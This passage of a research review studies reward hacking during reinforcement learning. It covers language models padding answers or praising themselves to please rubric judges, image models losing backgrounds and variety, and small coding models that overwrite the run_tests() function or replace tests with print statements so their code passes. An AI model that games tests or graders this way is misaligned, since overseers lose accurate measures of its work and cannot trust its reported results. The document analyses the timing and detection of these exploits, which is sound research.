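A model can also learn to score better with its judge without giving better answers. Developers now often train models for open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this on medical and science questions. With a weak judge, much of the gain in score disappeared when a panel of stronger models graded the same answers. A stronger judge was harder to exploit, but the answers still became less accurate,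 less concise, less relevant and worse overall, even as they became more complete. A plausible reason is that rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Adding a recommended item earns a point, and the padding or mistakes that come with it may not lower the score.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a model starts exploiting a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added biases deliberately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The judge's score alone stood in for the true reward. They defined onset as the first step at which the scores with and without the bonus had clearly separated and the feature was common among high-scoring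 answers. Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset led to reward hacking.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Test score at start | After training without bias | After training with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
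| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

Self-praise emerged last on both datasets and did the most damage, so a late onset doesn't mean the problem is mild. Onset came earlier for features that already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced both together. Six runs are too few to be sure of that. The models in the first two rows ended up slightly better than they began, so they don't count as hacked under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though they missed most of the improvement that clean training would have brought.

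Wang and colleagues describe a "rapid surge" after onset, but it was rapid only relative to the whole run. In five of the six runs, use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed format, which was harder for the model to produce, took about 140 steps to go from appearing in 20% of high-scoring answers to 30%. Someone checking every 20 steps would have had several readings during either change. Meanwhile, the proxy score kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score fell or leveled off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a remedy for rubric hacking, similarly reports that hacking sets in late in training and that scores taken only at the end of a run miss the degradation.

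A second judge may not detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the self-praising model trained to follow instructions scored 10.5, while the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader shares some of the planted biases.

Pleasing the judge can also raise the score without making the work worse. Wahi describes a system that revised its own prompt and raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision at identifying defects didn't change. The pass rate became useless as a measure of progress, but the case doesn't show how fast quality declines, because there was no decline.

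### Falling entropy in reasoning models

In math and coding, where a program checks the answer, the model can narrow even though the checker is accurate. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is now the model's performance, $H$ is its entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are again fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. By this account, the model gains accuracy by losing variety, and it stops improving when no variety is left. Lowering entropy from 0.6 to 0.3 gains $0.47a$, and lowering it from 0.3 to zero gains another $0.35a$.

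Jin and colleagues found that the trade isn't necessary. When they added a term to the training objective that held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on a competition math exam kept rising and ended up higher than in the ordinary run, where it rose sharply at first and then stalled. So the formula may describe training without such a term, but it doesn't hold in general. The ordinary training also hurt calibration. The model became more confident in both right and wrong answers, and the difference in confidence between them shrank.

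The speed at which entropy falls depends on the training settings. Jin and colleagues describe the fall as rapid under default settings, and it was faster when they made more updates per batch. In one of Verma's training runs, entropy collapsed as early as step 30. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy rose instead when they raised the limit on how much one update may increase a token's probability. Raising the limit too far causes a different failure, which *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls entropy explosion.

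### A slow decline followed by a collapse

One of Verma's runs contains both kinds of failure. The model was an agent that answers questions with the help of a search tool, and its reward was a weighted sum:

$$\text{reward} = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

F1 measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer. Grounding measures its overlap with the passages the agent retrieved. The other terms penalize frequent tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. Every term counts whether or not the answer is right, so an agent that makes one well-formed search and copies a wrong answer from the results still earns the grounding reward and avoids nearly all the penalties.

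The agent's average exact-match score, the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right, fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. By then, the training score had risen to about 0.50, grounding stood at 88%, and the agent was making about one query per question. It appeared to be searching in a disciplined way by every measure except accuracy. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the agent's outputs grew so long that they hit the length limit.

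Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but the logged figures show that it happened by step 1,000. It is less clear how gradual the first decline was, because the 6.9-point fall comes from two readings 500 steps apart. Accuracy could have fallen steadily or dropped more quickly somewhere between them. The log also doesn't give the number of questions behind each reading. The fall would be about 2.6 standard errors with 500 questions, but well within the noise with 36, a sample size that misled Verma in another comparison.

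Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse happened again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that the structure of the reward was the root cause, but two later runs make this less certain. In one, Verma tested the improved setup by switching back to the linear sum it had replaced, and the agent got worse without collapsing. In the other, the reward was F1 alone, with no extra terms to exploit, yet the agent still collapsed into repeated tool calls, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. The slow decline came before the collapse in the original run, but the collapse may have had a separate cause.

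## What is lost in image models, and how fast?

Anyone can see the damage in an image model's pictures, such as a third arm or an empty background. Researchers therefore often document it with sample pictures from one or two points in training. Fewer publish quality scores from many points, so the evidence is much better on what image models lose than on how quickly they lose it.

### How a reward reaches an image model

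Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. They start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. Early steps settle the layout and later ones fill in the details. A reward model normally scores only the finished image, so the training method needs a way to turn that score into changes to the steps that produced the image.

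Two methods from 2023 established approaches that later work follows. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. DRaFT calculates how small changes to the image would change the score, then adjusts the model directly toward a higher score. Hong and colleagues recount that DRaFT's developers already saw models lose diversity and take on visual patterns specific to the reward. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes similar damage from DRaFT and a related method, ReFL, which tend to produce overly bright or flashy images that often match the prompt less well.

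Image models get worse under DRaFT and ReFL, which use the reward model's gradient, and also under reinforcement learning, which uses only the score. Some researchers suspected that using the gradient made DRaFT and ReFL especially prone to reward hacking. Most recent experiments use Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO, two adaptations of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. A flow-matching model normally turns a given noise pattern into the same image every time, so both methods add randomness to the denoising steps to make the rollouts differ.

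### One model under four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared rewards on the same model, Janus-Pro-1B. This one-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards:

- HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between images
- an object detector, which looks for the objects named in the prompt
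- a matching model, which judges whether the image fits the prompt
- HPS and the detector combined

During training, they tracked eight measures of image quality, most of which played no part in the reward.

The detector and the matching model had similar effects. Their own scores rose steadily, while HPS declined, along with a predicted aesthetic score and a measure of technical image quality. The scenes also became simpler, since a detector can easily recognize a cow in the middle of a plain picture, and adding an interesting landscape behind it doesn't raise the score.

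With HPS as the reward, the losses were almost the reverse. HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while the detector and matching scores fell. Backgrounds and colors became more vivid, until many images looked oversaturated and unrealistic. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier and more moderate, but the images were still too saturated. Three broader measures, including one designed to cover both quality and prompt matching, did not improve consistently under any of the rewards.

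### Why artifacts survive every reward

Artifacts appeared under all four rewards. To test whether reward models detect them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, and the pair contained one image that people had judged free of artifacts and one with visible artifacts. A reward model got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

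| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than chance and the aesthetic score did somewhat worse. The detector and the matching model rarely scored the flawed image higher, but they tied on more than two thirds of the pairs. When their scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three quarters of the time. Under GRPO, a tie between a clean image and a flawed one doesn't discourage the flaw. Adding the detector to HPS therefore combines a usually tied score with a nearly random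 one, which may be why the combination didn't remove artifacts.

ArtifactReward, the last scorer in the table, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" relative to both answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labeled samples to automatically improve the wording of the question, without retraining the vision-language model. In each round, the procedure collected images that the current wording misjudged, used them to generate new wordings and kept the best ones. The final version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and excludes deliberately surreal effects. Its 80% accuracy may be optimistic, because the test pairs may overlap with the images used to refine the question.

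They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward for both Janus-Pro-1B and a 7-billion-parameter version, and had GPT-4o rate the realism of the resulting images.

| Training reward | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
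| Matching model | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, and the 7B model trained on HPS gained the most. But it lowered the aesthetic rating of the models trained on HPS, from 0.612 to 0.547 for the 1B model, probably because the colors became less vivid. Most of the improvements were smaller on a second benchmark with different judges.

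The ratings of runs trained without ArtifactReward make it harder to call all these runs reward hacking. Every reward made the 1B model's images more realistic than before training. The 7B model, which started out better, lost realism only when trained on HPS alone or the detector alone. The HPS ratings presumably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse that Hong and colleagues report for that run. Some of the artifacts may have been present before training. ArtifactReward scores did not rise meaningfully under any of the original rewards, which fits with training either leaving existing flaws in place or adding new ones.

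### Missing backgrounds and the KL penalty

Training on rewards that check for specific objects can remove much of the scene from a model's images. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two versions of the open image model Stable Diffusion for 300 iterations. Their method adds a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image, so that each denoising step gets its own feedback. One of the rewards was GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

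On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval score rose from 0.20 to 0.98. The images often contained the right objects, but the background was simplified or missing. GenEval doesn't score the background, so omitting it doesn't lower the score. Liang and colleagues write that such shortcuts can appear very early in training and are typically worse under checkable rewards than under human-preference rewards, where the images tend to settle into recurring styles and colors. Training on HPS as well kept the scenes richer and delayed the shortcuts, but they could still dominate in a long enough run.

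Liang and colleagues also tried a KL penalty. It slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty showed similar damage. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes the timescale.

Suppose backgrounds disappear as the GenEval score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A run without the penalty might cover that range between steps 80 and 100, and a penalized run between steps 240 and 300. Backgrounds in the penalized run start disappearing later and take three times as many steps to disappear, so the degradation looks more gradual, even though the damage at any given GenEval score is the same in both runs.

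This finding comes from comparing images by eye, and some measurements suggest that a KL penalty can do more. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0. The methods included DDPO and DPOK, which is similar to DDPO but includes a KL penalty.

| Measure | Starting model | DDPO | DPOK |
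|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (the reward) | 5.51 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Visual difference between images (higher is more diverse) | 0.646 | 0.601 | 0.643 |
| Inception score (higher is better) | 30.3 | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| NIQE, a measure of unnatural texture (lower is better) | 4.13 | 6.97 | 4.80 |
| Spectral entropy, a rough measure of detail | 11.34 | 10.98 | 11.30 |

At nearly the same reward, DPOK lost less on every measure. If a KL penalty only delayed the damage, the two methods should have lost similar amounts. But DPOK stopped at a slightly lower aesthetic score, and the methods differ in more than the penalty. The reward was also a learned aesthetic score instead of a checklist of objects, so a KL penalty may protect quality under some rewards and only delay the damage under others.

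### A fault in the limit on updates

Both the reward and the training algorithm contribute to the damage. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the damage to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far the policy can move in one update. Clipping uses the ratio $r$ of the new policy's probability for a denoising step to the old policy's probability for the same step. A step from a high-scoring image stops influencing the update once $r$ rises above a limit just over 1, and a step from a low-scoring image stops influencing it once $r$ falls below a matching limit just under 1.

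In a flow-matching model, each denoising step is a random draw from a bell curve around the predicted next image. Suppose an update moves the center of that curve by $d$, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If $z$ is the random draw, then

$$\log r = -\frac{d^2}{2} - d\,z$$

The ratio exceeds 1 only when $z$ is below $-d/2$. The chance of this is almost 50% for a tiny update, 16% when $d$ is 2 and 2% when $d$ is 4. A typical step is therefore less likely to reach the upper limit as updates get larger, although the limit is most needed for large updates.

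In the Flow-GRPO run that Wang, Liang and colleagues examined, the upper limit on the ratio never took effect, and the lower limit did so only at the last denoising step. Some denoising steps also had about 20 times as much influence on the update as others. GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio so that both limits work, and it evens out the steps' influence.

They tested it with three rewards: the detector-based GenEval, a score for rendering text correctly, and PickScore, a human-preference score. As a stand-in for the true reward, they averaged the scores from three other image scorers, with the starting model set to 1.

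| Model and reward | Steps | Proxy at start | Proxy after standard training | Quality after standard training | Quality with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 480 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1,020 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
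| FLUX.1-dev, text | 540 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With GRPO-Guard, the final proxy rewards were almost the same or slightly higher, so the better quality doesn't come from optimizing the proxy less. GRPO-Guard prevented nearly all of the measured loss in the first text run but only about a third in the first GenEval run. The clipping fault probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the GRPO-Guard runs also used a lower learning rate, a third of the standard rate on Stable Diffusion and two thirds on FLUX. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct a flawed reward.

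They also looked at what a hacked model predicts at each stage of denoising. In the early stages, it fixed the layout too soon and showed little besides the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. In the late stages, it could no longer refine fine details and left noise in the finished image. A single training run can therefore cause both missing backgrounds and lost detail, which arise at different stages of denoising.

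In the PickScore row, the standard run produced nearly identical faces from different random seeds, along with distorted bodies, even though the other scorers also rated the images higher than at the start. All three scorers rate one image at a time, so they can't detect repetition across images.

### Loss of variety

Measuring variety requires comparing many images. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts that ask for different kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and lighting. They used it to compare FLUX.1-dev before and after training on HPS.

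| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Identity score (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Spread of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variation in lighting and tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by three quarters and variation in lighting and tone by more than half. The prompts ask for specific styles, so the trained models also failed to follow instructions. They used their usual look even when the prompt asked for black and white. Two general quality scores still rose slightly after Flow-GRPO. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt helped on most measures, but DanceGRPO's style coverage fell further, to 0.108.

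Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, offer a simple model of why variety disappears. Suppose a prompt can lead to several kinds of image, such as front and side views of an elephant. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the outputs and earns an average reward $\bar r_k$, its share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all outputs. A kind that scores above average keeps growing until it has replaced the others. With two equally common kinds whose rewards differ by 0.01, the better one makes up 90% of the outputs after about 220 units of time and 99% after about 460. The narrowing is smooth, and even a trivial advantage is enough to cause it eventually.

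GRPO can make it faster than this model suggests, because it divides reward differences by their standard deviation within the group. If all front views score 0.801 and all side views 0.800, the advantages are the same as if the scores were 1 and 0. In practice, scores also vary among images of the same kind, so a small gap between kinds matters less.

A KL penalty should slow the narrowing, but the usual form is weak where variety is most at stake. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that about 66% of the variation between images from the same prompt is determined in the first third of the denoising steps. For a single step, the penalty is

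$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \bar x_{\text{new}} - \bar x_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2 \Delta t}$$

where the numerator is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Delta t$ the step size. The noise is greatest in the early steps. Where it is ten times as strong, the same change in the prediction costs only a hundredth as much.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) also reports large losses despite a KL penalty. It measures recall, roughly the share of the starting model's range of images that the trained model still covers. In two sets of GRPO runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the penalty, recall fell from 1 before training to 0.12 in one set and 0.04 in the other.

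Liu, Huang and colleagues instead penalize changes only in the early steps, without dividing by the noise, and add a bonus for unusual images. Their models were 14% to 19% more diverse than Flow-GRPO models of similar quality. They ran Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty because the penalty slowed improvement too much, so the comparison doesn't show how much better their penalty is than the usual one.

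### How fast the losses came

Most losses look gradual where researchers measured quality repeatedly. The clearest case is the fall in aesthetic scores under the detector and matching rewards, which Hong and colleagues tracked over roughly 3,000 steps. They report no collapse. Oversaturation under HPS also seems to have built up gradually, while the HPS score was still rising.

In the GRPO-Guard experiments, the quality score and the sample images both suggest that quality did not fall suddenly, although Wang, Liang and colleagues call the decline "sharp" and "rapid." In the standard text-rendering run, the damage began around the middle of training, and text then took up more and more of each image until the rest of the scene hardly mattered. If quality fell steadily from the midpoint of the 480-step run to its end, the middle 80% of the decline took 192 steps. That is 40% of the run, well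 above the 10% cutoff for a sudden decline.

Most measurements of variety come only from before and after training. Liu, Huang and colleagues plotted it throughout, and they describe the standard model's outputs as becoming alike in the later stages. They call this a "premature collapse," but they compare a faster decline with a slower one and report no sudden drop. In the run with their own method, which adds a bonus for unusual images, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the bonus helped the model keep producing such views.

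For some failures, the only evidence is example pictures. Liang and colleagues show backgrounds going missing early in training, but don't measure how the share of affected images grew. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows two late failures in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. By step 780, the model was adding people the prompts didn't mention, and drifting toward an animated style when the prompt didn't ask for realism.

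Liu, Yang and colleagues trained on their own reward model, which tended to score images with people higher. They also tracked PickScore, which wasn't part of the reward. At first both scores rose, but later PickScore leveled off or fell while the reward fluctuated or stopped rising. Images from step 780 already show the failures, but finding out when they started and how fast they spread would require counting unrequested people in images from many earlier checkpoints.

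Researchers describe only one failure as a collapse at a particular point, the HPS run in Hong and colleagues' experiment. They end that run's plots at step 1,200, just before the collapse, so it is unknown how many steps the collapse took. It may also have been training instability rather than reward hacking. That would be the case if the HPS score fell along with the other metrics, but their description only covers the run's metrics in general.

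## How does an exploit take over a coding model?

Coding experiments give much better evidence on timing than image experiments, because a program can label every rollout as honest or cheating at every training step. In small models, an exploit often goes from rare to dominant within tens of steps. When this happens depends on how hard the honest task is, the training settings and chance.

### A flaw that pays as well as a solution

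In these experiments, the model writes code to solve a programming problem and earns a reward if the code passes a set of tests. Sometimes a flaw lets the code pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Exploiting the flaw earns the same reward as an honest solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the expected reward depends only on how many answers the checker accepts, so a rising reward can't show whether the model is getting better at coding or at cheating.

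*Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a simple flaw of this kind. The prompt says a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, but nobody tells the model this. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Yet cheating answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, the model cheated on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

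### Cheating that fails before it works

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to the test function without suggesting that they use it. The models were Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and the training was 200 steps of GRPO on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs, each with a different random seed:

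1. Until about step 10, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of the rewrites failed.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time successfully, and cheating dominated the rest of training.

The early rewrites failed because they still checked the code. A model might write a faulty sorting function along with a test requiring [3, 1, 2] to become [1, 2, 3], and its own code would fail that test. The later rewrites replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail.

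By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. Without write access, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without the flaw. Llama-3.2-3B solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8%.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like, and that this improved their cheating. A simpler explanation is that print-only rewrites always earn the full reward, so once a few rollouts try one, training will favor them over rewrites that can fail.

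### Why scarce honest reward helps the exploit

Suppose GRPO samples 16 rollouts on a problem, and one cheats successfully while the other 15 compile but fail. The cheating rollout's advantage is 3.87. If eight of the other 15 had solved the problem, its advantage would be only 0.88, the same as each honest solution's. GRPO therefore reinforces the exploit most strongly on problems the model can't solve.

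When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still reached it. Because easier problems differ from hard ones in other ways too, Wu and Tang also limited honest reward directly. In separate training runs, they let at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct rollouts influence each update. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating took over in both models.

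This is good evidence that scarce reward for honest solutions makes the exploit take over sooner, at least in these two models. It also counts against the idea that the honest phase teaches the models to cheat better. If they needed that practice, learning less from honest solutions should have delayed the takeover.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a similar effect outside coding. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow writing instructions and secretly rewarded it for using the word "silver." When the model earned the instruction-following reward only by following every instruction, which it almost never did, half of its answers contained "silver" after 38 training steps. When it had seven instructions and could earn partial credit, reaching that share took 77 steps.

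The exploit took over in only 47 steps when the instructions were so easy that the model followed them perfectly from the start. When every rollout already earns the honest reward, that reward gives none of them an advantage, so it can't compete with the exploit. Honest reward seems to slow the takeover most while the model can still improve at the task.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, had a similar experience with larger open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The cheating became more consistent after they moved to harder problems, filtered so that a strong commercial model solved only about 5% of them.

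### An internal signal that rises with cheating

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of cheating inside the models. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations unrelated to coding. In one pair, the speaker either closes support tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They ran 60 of the pairs through each model and averaged the differences in its internal activations:

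$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation vector for the sentence that takes the shortcut, $h_i^{-}$ is the vector for its honest counterpart, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A rollout's shortcut score measures how far its activations point along the resulting "shortcut" direction, $d$. The score correctly ordered all 20 remaining pairs.

The average shortcut score rose with the share of cheating rollouts in runs with the flaw and stayed flat in runs without it. A cheating rollout had a higher shortcut score than a non-cheating one 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for scores on directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. Scores on directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely than the shortcut score did.

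A score can track cheating this well without giving any advance warning. Suppose cheating rollouts always score 2 and all others always score 1. The average is 1.1 when 10% of rollouts cheat and 1.9 when 90% do, and it rises only because more rollouts cheat. Wu and Tang show that the score and the cheating rise together, but not that the score rises first.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did find a signal that rose before the cheating did. At each checkpoint, they showed a 14-billion-parameter coding model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests and how it exploited them. The share of solutions on which the model gave strong answers to all three questions passed 35% near step 124. The model's own cheating rate passed 25% near step 164. The 40-step gap depends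 partly on those two thresholds, but the order was the same with nearby values.

### How much the timing varies

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies when exploits take over, using 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters under 33 combinations of settings. Most runs had the run_tests() flaw. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could earn the full reward by hard-coding their answers.

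They set the threshold for onset at half of all rollouts:

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

$H_t$ is the share of cheating rollouts at step $t$. If a run never reaches half, they record its last step as the onset.

For the run_tests() flaw, this definition counts failed attempts to cheat, as well as correct solutions that come with weakened tests. Onset can therefore come before the model gets worse at coding, or even before cheating raises its reward. Many of the failed rewrites in Wu and Tang's first phase would probably count. *Steering RL Training* instead dates the takeover to the first step where successful cheats outnumber correct solutions. If 20% of rollouts cheat successfully, 15% are correct and 65% fail without trying to cheat, the exploit has taken over by that definition but not by Deng and colleagues'.

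Onset varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. For each of eight combinations of settings, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The predictions differed from the actual median by 23.5% on average.

### Why the initial cheating rate isn't enough

An exploit might start to take over sooner if the model already cheats more often before training. Prime Intellect found roughly this pattern when it rewarded different words in stories about an ancient forest.

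| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The three lowest rates match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100, so a very low starting rate delayed the exploit but didn't stop it.

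Deng and colleagues found no simple link in their coding runs between how often a model cheated at the start and how soon it reached onset. One starting model cheated more often than another but took much longer to reach onset, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different settings. Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, so its results suggest that the starting rate matters when everything else is equal, but other conditions may matter more in practice.

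The starting rate can also combine behaviors that spread differently. In Deng and colleagues' hard-coding runs, most early answers that passed only the example tests were ordinary failed attempts. Answers that clearly hard-coded the examples were rarer, but they eventually took over.

### How SimHack simulates a training run

SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset before a planned run begins. It doesn't model the network's parameters. For each training problem, it tracks only the probabilities that the model will solve it, cheat or do something else, which usually means fail. It works in five steps:

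1. Estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the model many times on every problem before training.
2. Take the problems scheduled for the next training step and randomly draw outcomes for them from the current probabilities.
3. Convert the rewards for those outcomes into advantages, much as GRPO does.
4. Use the advantages to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including problems not scheduled for that step.
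5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned run, then record the onset.

Deng and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times to get a range of likely onsets. Apart from some smoothing over time, the fourth step follows this formula:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

$\Delta_t$ starts at zero and measures how far training has shifted the log-odds of a behavior on one problem, relative to the "something else" category. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens earlier shifts, $b_t$ adds a new one, and $\eta_t$ scales the update to the learning rate. If cheating starts at 1% and its log-odds rise by 0.5 per step while nothing else changes, it reaches 11% after five steps and 60% after ten.

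Both $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the outcomes just drawn and on how strongly each problem influences the others. The simulator learns these influences from a few real runs by adjusting them until its predicted probabilities match the observed outcomes. A successful cheat on one problem can then make cheating more likely on problems the model hasn't yet seen in training.

The learned influences also show which problems help an exploit spread. A grid-coloring problem ranked highest in the hard-coding runs. The cheating answer returned the right number for the example grids and zero for every other size.

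### How accurate the predictions are

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings. They compared SimHack's errors with the errors in the estimates from five real runs.

| Setting for the larger model | Error in median onset, SimHack | Error, five real runs |
|---|---|---|
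| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, version 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, version 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems most prone to cheating first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems most prone to cheating last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack's predicted ranking of the settings also had a higher correlation with the actual ranking, 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the estimates from five real runs. A simulator can be more accurate than real runs because the median of 100 simulations is less noisy than the median of only five runs.

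The zeros in the first row probably mean that most runs with the lower learning rate never reached onset, so the last step was counted as both the predicted and the actual onset. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack's advantage also nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most to someone deciding when to stop a run. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs reach onset, penalizing late predictions more than early ones. The average loss was 7.9% for SimHack and 8.3% for the five real runs.

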